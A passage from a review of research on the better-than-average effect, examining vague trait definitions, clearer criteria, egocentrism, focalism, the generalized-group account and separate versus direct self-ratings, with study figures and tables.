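If people exploit vague definitions, they should rate themselves further above average on personality traits than on abilities, because "kind" is more open to interpretation than "good at mathematics". Zell and colleagues found this difference in their meta-analysis. The effect was 0.89 in the 164 samples that rated traits and 0.51 in the 65 that rated abilities (p < .001). These effects are roughly equivalent to 83% and 73% of people calling themselves above average on a forced-choice question. Under the most severe assumption about publication bias, the effect for abilities fell to 0.09, or about 54% of people. That assumption is probably too harsh, but the evidence for a general effect on abilities is still less secure than the overall average suggests.

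The difference between traits and abilities has other possible causes. Traits are harder to check. An exam can disprove an exaggerated claim about mathematical ability, but there is no such test for kindness, so a person could exaggerate their kindness even under an ordinary definition of the word. Many traits also concern morality, which people may care about more, and some abilities are so hard that most people rate themselves below average on them. The comparison is between different sets of studies, so it can't separate these causes.

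Liang and colleagues tried to separate some of the explanations in two preregistered studies of Belgian students, with 134 and 316 participants. The students compared themselves with their average peer on a scale from −3 to +3 and also rated the traits. In the larger study, they rated themselves much further above their average peer on moral traits such as loyalty (1.02) than on agentic traits, which concern ability and assertiveness (0.23). But they considered the moral traits less open to interpretation (3.56 against 3.95 on a seven-point scale), so vagueness can't explain why people feel especially superior in morality.

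Moral traits were harder to check, as expected (4.10 against 4.51 for ease of checking). This didn't explain the gap either, because among positive traits, people claimed slightly less superiority on those that were harder to check. Liang and colleagues think a likelier reason is that morality is important to how people see themselves, which is closer to the motive explanation.

The second study also provides some support for Dunning's idea. It measured separately whether a word is open to interpretation and whether it applies to many behaviours. The 1989 studies used "ambiguity" in the second sense. Students who found the positive moral traits broader, relative to the agentic ones, also claimed relatively more superiority on them. These ratings may also miss some of the vagueness that matters, because someone with a firm private definition of "honest" will probably say the word is clear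 even if their neighbour defines it differently.

### Clear criteria as a remedy

In Behavioral Scientist, Moore advises defining the standard. Employees who know exactly what earns a promotion should be less likely to think they were unfairly passed over. Moore also reports far fewer complaints about grades after showing students examples of excellent work and explaining how the grades were calculated. As evidence, Moore cites a study in which people claimed to be well above average in driving skill, but much less so on seven specific skills, such as braking, signalling and checking blind spots.

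The seven skills match those used by Roy and Liersch in *I am a better driver than you think* (2013). Their results are weaker than Moore describes. In one experiment, 79 California students placed themselves, on average, at the 66.6th percentile for driving in general. Another 87 students each rated themselves on one specific skill, and their average was the 63.8th percentile. The difference was not significant (p = .39), and the second group still placed itself well above the 50th percentile. Some of the skills, such as alertness and patience, may also have been too vague for a good test.

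Students expected other people to agree with them more closely when they rated specific skills. Those who rated driving in general thought that others would put them 6.0 percentile points lower than they put themselves. For specific skills, this gap was 2.4 points, but the reduction was not significant either. A further experiment used a ten-point description of good driving from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation. The gap was 5.4 points for students who didn't see the description, 5.0 for those who only read it and 1.3 for those told to use it. The reduction for those who used it was significant.

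Roy and Liersch also found that students rated themselves higher on the driving skills they considered more important, as we would expect if people choose their own definitions of good driving. In their first experiment, 88 students rated themselves at 81 out of 100 on the skill they considered most important and 63 on the least important. The differences were no longer significant when the researchers reordered the skills by how important the students thought they were to other people. The students may have chosen their priorities to suit their strengths, or practised the skills they valued.

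Clearer criteria thus made students expect more agreement about their driving but did not lower their self-ratings much. Students who had to use the Safety Council's definition put themselves at the 69th percentile, compared with the 72nd for those who used their own.

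## Egocentrism, focalism and comparison with a group

People who agree on what a trait means may still compare themselves with others inaccurately, even if they have no wish to flatter themselves.

Chambers and Windschitl divide a comparison into three stages. Suppose a student has to say how helpful she is compared with the average student. She first recalls information about herself and about other students. She then judges her own helpfulness and theirs in absolute terms. Finally, she combines the two judgments into an answer, such as "a bit more helpful than average". To avoid bias, she would have to search equally hard for information about both, judge both by the same standard and give the two judgments equal weight.

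Three habits can interfere when people compare themselves with others. Egocentrism means giving more weight to information about oneself than to information about others. Focalism means giving more weight to the target, which is what the question asks about, than to the referent, which is the standard of comparison. According to the generalized-group account, people judge any individual, not only themselves, differently from a group or an abstract average.

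| Stage | Egocentrism | Focalism | Generalized group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit information | One's own actions come to mind first and most easily | The wording draws attention to the target | One person is easier to picture than a group |
| Judge each party | People credit themselves, but not others, for good intentions | No effect | It is hard to sum up many different people |
| Form the comparison | The self-rating counts for more | The target's rating counts for more | The individual's rating counts for more |

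In the usual question, "How helpful are you compared with the average student?", "you" are the self, the target of the comparison and an individual compared with a group. Egocentrism, focalism and comparison with a group therefore push the answer in the same direction, and researchers can't separate their effects with an ordinary survey.

### How unequal weights produce the effect

A simple formula shows what happens at the last stage. People rate themselves and others from 0 to 10, with 5 as the middle of the scale, and combine the ratings like this:

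comparison = w(self) × (self − 5) − w(other) × (other − 5)

A positive result means that people put themselves above the other person. The weights below are invented for illustration.

| Method | Weights (self, other) | Easy skill, both rated 8 | Hard skill, both rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How good are you compared with the average person?" | 0.8, 0.2 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| "How good is the average person compared with you?" | 0.6, 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
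| Two separate ratings, subtracted | Equal | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, for example, 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. When both parties have the same rating, the bias is the difference between the weights multiplied by the distance of that rating from 5. People who combine ratings this way place themselves above average at things everyone does well and below average at things everyone does badly, although they don't believe they differ from anyone else. A motive to think well of oneself doesn't predict the below-average ratings.

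### Easy and hard skills

Kruger tested this prediction in 1999 by asking students to compare themselves with their classmates on four easy abilities, such as using a computer mouse, and four hard ones, such as computer programming. They rated themselves above average on the easy abilities and below average on all the hard ones except telling jokes. Their comparisons followed their ratings of their own ability much more closely than their ratings of their classmates' ability. According to Chambers and Windschitl, the students did not consider the hard abilities any less desirable or important, so caring less about those abilities doesn't explain why they rated themselves lower on them.

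A preregistered replication that recruited 756 American online workers produced much the same pattern. The 240 participants who rated Kruger's original abilities put themselves above average on all four easy abilities and below average on three of the four hard ones. Other participants rated easier or harder versions of the same abilities, such as driving an automatic car at home or a manual car abroad. The worse-than-average effect disappeared with the easier versions, and the better-than-average effect was no longer clear with the harder ones.

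Unlike Kruger's students, the participants who rated the original abilities found the easy ones more desirable (8.7 against 7.6 out of 10), so a motive may account for part of the difference between easy and hard abilities. But it can't explain why they rated themselves below average at the hard ones, since they considered all eight abilities desirable.

Zell and colleagues' meta-analysis included seven samples in which people rated both easy and hard abilities. The mean effect was 1.10 for easy abilities and −0.52 for hard ones, roughly equivalent to 87% and 27% of people calling themselves above average on a forced-choice question. No other moderator in the meta-analysis reversed the effect.

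The two figures also suggest that unequal weights are only part of the explanation. If they were all of it, and the hard abilities were as far below the middle of the scale as the easy ones were above it, the two effects would be equally large. But the better-than-average effect is about twice the size of its opposite, so something else may also raise ratings on every ability. Alternatively, the hard abilities may not have been hard enough for a fair comparison.

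Windschitl, Kruger and Simms (2003), in *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People’s Optimism in Competitions*, found the same pattern when people predicted who would win a contest. In one experiment, students estimated their chances of beating another student in each of 30 trivia categories, half of them easy, such as fast food chains, and half hard, such as baroque music. Each category would have one winner, so the estimates should have averaged 50%, but they averaged 55% for the easy categories and 25% for the hard ones.

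Participants recognised that both players would know a lot about easy categories, such as fast food, and little about hard ones, such as baroque music. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own knowledge at 4.9 for easy categories and 2.1 for hard ones, and their opponent's at 5.0 and 2.5. But they largely ignored the opponent's knowledge when they estimated their chances of winning. This is good evidence that the bias can arise at the third stage, after people have judged both parties sensibly.

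The same researchers also had 97 students play poker for chips. In half the hands, certain cards were wild, so players could use them as any card. Wild cards help all players equally, but the students bet 23% to 29% more in those hands. They bet more even before they had seen their cards, so they weren't just reacting to unusually good hands. But some players may have bet more because wild cards make the game more exciting.

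### Swapping the target and the referent

Researchers can separate egocentrism from focalism by asking people to compare another person with themselves, rather than themselves with the other person. Egocentrism should still lead people to give more weight to information about themselves, but focalism should now lead them to give more weight to information about the other person, so the bias should shrink.

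In the trivia experiment, Windschitl and colleagues asked half the students to estimate their opponent's chance of winning. These students gave the opponent a 48% chance in the easy categories and 57% in the hard ones. They were still thinking mostly about their own knowledge, but the gap between easy and hard categories was only 9 percentage points, compared with 30 when students estimated their own chances. If the effects of egocentrism and focalism simply add together, egocentrism contributed about 20 points to the 30-point gap and focalism about 10. This is a rough calculation from the averages, and the split would probably differ in other settings.

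Eiser, Pahl and Prins (2001) asked students to predict how they would do in an exam compared with other typical students. Chambers and Windschitl report that the students expected to do much better than the others, and that these comparisons correlated with their predictions of their own performance but not with their predictions of other students' performance. When students instead predicted how others would do compared with them, the bias was smaller and the comparisons correlated with both sets of predictions. Zell and colleagues cite later work by Pahl and Eiser in which the same change of wording reduced the better-than-average effect itself.

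Moore and Kim (2003) tested a comparison that didn't involve the self. Participants took either an easy or a hard quiz, and some then bet that one randomly chosen person had outscored another. They bet more after the easy quiz. An easy quiz gives no reason to back one stranger over another, so participants must have thought mainly about how well the person they were betting on would do. Neither egocentrism nor vanity can explain this result, because participants weren't betting on themselves.

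### Individuals and groups

A better-than-average effect for strangers is also the main evidence for the generalized-group account. Chambers and Windschitl describe a 1996 study by Klar, Medding and Sarel in which nursing students judged a randomly chosen fellow student less likely to get divorced than the other students in the group, although they had nothing obvious to gain from thinking so.

Klar and Giladi (1997) found that Israeli participants rated a random member of a well-liked group more favourably than the group as a whole, but rated a random member of Hamas as more dislikable than other members of Hamas. The participants knew little about these individuals beyond details such as an ID number. A general tendency to be kind to individuals would not explain the harsher rating of the Hamas member.

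Giladi and Klar (2002) found similar results with soaps and songs. They suggested that when people compare one item with its group, they partly compare it with items in general. Suppose that every soap in a set rates 8 for pleasantness, while soaps in general rate 5. If people use a standard of 6.5, halfway between the two, each soap in the set will seem more pleasant than the others. In a set of unpleasant soaps, each will seem less pleasant than the others.

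The generalized-group account works less well for the standard survey question. Chambers and Windschitl point out that when people compare themselves with "the average person", the group and people in general are the same, so there is no second standard to interfere. The account must then rely on the other processes in the table, such as the difficulty of picturing an average.

A more direct test has people compare themselves with an average and with an individual. Alicke and colleagues (1995) found that students showed a larger effect when they compared themselves with the average student than with one randomly chosen student. This fits the account, but the students had seen or learned something about that individual, which may have reduced the bias for other reasons. The effect also persisted in comparisons with the individual.

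In 2008, Krizan and Suls compared egocentrism, focalism and the generalized-group account as explanations of the better-than-average effect. Zell and colleagues cite this work and that of Alicke and colleagues as evidence that people rate themselves above specific individuals as well as above groups. Comparison with a group therefore can't be the only cause.

### When heavier weight on the self is sensible

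People can reasonably give themselves more weight in a comparison, because they know more about themselves than about others. Suppose you know almost nothing about ancient Mesopotamia and have to guess whether you would beat a stranger in a quiz on it. You are sure that you know very little but can only guess how much the stranger knows, so it is reasonable to expect to lose. If everyone reasons this way, most people will expect to lose, although half of them will win. As with rational updating from one's own driving record, individually sensible judgments can look biased when a researcher averages them.

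In one version of this argument, Moore and Small (2007) proposed that people make less extreme estimates of others because they know less about them. Tappin and McKay allowed for this caution in their study of moral traits. It should produce a gap between self-ratings and ratings of others even when people make the two separately. In the trivia experiments, separate ratings showed little or no such gap, so Chambers and Windschitl doubt that this process explains much of the result there.

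Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues (2008), in *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons*, tested the other version, in which people have similar estimates for both parties but rely less on the estimate they are unsure of. If so, the bias should shrink as people learn more about the other party.

Their third experiment was the strongest, because it directly varied how much students knew about their opponent. In a war game, 150 students each commanded an army and estimated its chance of beating another student's. The two armies were always equal, either both strong or both weak. All students saw ratings of ten features of their own army, but some saw only one feature of the enemy's and others saw ten.

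| Information about the enemy | Both armies strong | Both armies weak |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 67% | 54% |
| Ten features | 52% | 57% |

Students who had little information about the enemy were more confident when both armies were strong than when both were weak. This difference disappeared when they had equal information about both armies (the small reversal was not significant). But the average estimate was above 50% in all four conditions. Giving more weight to their own army's strength would have made students with weak armies pessimistic, so something else, perhaps a wish to win, seems to have raised their estimates.

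In another of these experiments, Kruger and colleagues asked 32 students to predict the outcome of a trivia contest between someone they knew from high school and a stranger sitting next to them. They gave their acquaintance a 62% chance of winning in easy categories and 45% in hard ones. This pattern resembled egocentrism even though the students were not judging themselves, which suggests that knowing more about one party can be enough to produce it. Windschitl and colleagues likewise found that the gap between easy and hard categories was 32 points when students imagined playing a stranger but 11 when they imagined playing a friend.

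None of this can justify focalism. Changing "How good are you compared with her?" to "How good is she compared with you?" gives people no new information, so their answers should change only in sign. When Moore and Kim's participants bet on one stranger against another, they knew equally little about both. Chambers and Windschitl note that people have no general reason to be more confident about the party a question makes the target.

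The war game is hard to reconcile with focalism, though. Students' own armies were the target throughout, so focalism should have made students more confident when their armies were strong, even when they had full information about the enemy. A rough confidence interval from the published statistics runs from −13 to +3 percentage points, which allows for only a small focalism effect. People may rely on the wording of a question mainly when they have little other information.

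### What separate ratings leave over

Asking people to rate themselves and the average person separately should remove focalism, because each is the target of its own question. It should also remove any bias from weighting one rating more than the other. Zell and colleagues compared the better-than-average effect across methods.

| Method | Samples | dz | dz assuming severe publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
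| Forced choice | 7 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Direct | 120 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Indirect | 102 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Percentile | 45 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The direct method gives a significantly larger effect than the indirect one (p = .002), as egocentrism and focalism predict. The percentile method fits less well, because it also makes the self the target of a single question but gives the smallest effect. Zell and colleagues suggest that percentiles allow people to claim a slight advantage, such as the 52nd percentile, whereas a forced choice does not. The methods also come from different studies of different traits, so the gap of 0.21 between direct and indirect ratings does not isolate the effect of unequal weights. Indirect studies that varied whether people rated themselves or the average person first had a mean effect of 0.83, close to the figure for direct ratings.

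Zell and colleagues argue that egocentrism and focalism cannot fully explain the effect, since a large effect (0.70) remains when people rate themselves and others separately. That is right if egocentrism means only giving unequal weight to oneself and others at the last stage of the judgment. But some processes that need no motive happen earlier, and Chambers and Windschitl explain why these still affect separate ratings, so the remaining effect is not a measure of vanity. People rating their own helpfulness can easily recall times when they helped, but they recall fewer examples of other people's help and so rate others lower. Kruger and Gilovich (2004) found that people also credit themselves for meaning to be friendly, but judge others without regard to their intentions.

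For some qualities, the better-than-average effect almost disappears when people rate themselves and their peers separately. In a 1999 study by Klar and Giladi, students said they were happier than their peers when they compared the two directly, but their separate ratings showed no difference.

Another way to test these explanations is to distract people while they make their ratings. In a 1995 experiment by Alicke and colleagues, the effect persisted under distraction. Zell and colleagues take this as evidence against most cognitive explanations, which they think require careful thought about oneself and others. But egocentrism comes from too little thought about others, so distraction should increase it.

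Kruger's 1999 experiments support this. Distraction increased the better-than-average effect for easy skills such as reading, and also the worse-than-average effect for hard ones such as riding a unicycle. The second result counts against the better-than-average heuristic, because people who fall back on "I am better than average" should rate themselves higher on hard skills too. It also counts against the idea that people deliberately discount what they are unsure of, since distraction should make that harder. Chambers and Windschitl caution that the experiment doesn't identify the process. Distracted people may start from their own ability and fail to adjust, or they may never recall anything about others.

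The two methods can detect different biases in the same people. Scherer, Bruchmann and colleagues (2016), in *Sources of Bias in Peoples’ Social-Comparative Estimates of Food Consumption*, asked 102 adults in Iowa how much they ate of eight foods compared with their peers. Each food was either common or uncommon, and either healthy or unhealthy. Egocentrism should lead people to think they eat less than others of uncommon foods, such as cauliflower, because they notice that they rarely eat them and forget that others rarely do either. A wish to seem healthy should instead lower their estimates for unhealthy foods.

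| Foods | Direct comparison | Separate ratings, subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Common | −0.47 | −0.74 |
| Uncommon | −1.14 | −0.71 |
| Healthy | −0.73 | −0.36 |
| Unhealthy | −0.88 | −1.08 |

The direct comparisons are on a scale from −2 to +2 and the figures from separate ratings are in weekly servings, so figures can be compared only within a column. Direct comparisons depended on how common the food was, but not significantly on how healthy it was. With separate ratings, the reverse was true. Scherer and colleagues found a similar pattern with 32 foods in two small student samples, although the effect of healthiness on direct comparisons was close to significant (p = .054). Another experiment used broad categories such as fibre, salt and saturated fat, and did not vary how common the items were. Healthiness affected the results of both methods, but it affected separate ratings more.

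These results suggest that direct questions, the most common method in this research, are less sensitive for detecting a motive. The link between healthiness and motive is still an inference. News about obesity could lead people to overestimate how many french fries others eat, and adults who answer an advertisement about food habits may really eat better than their neighbours.
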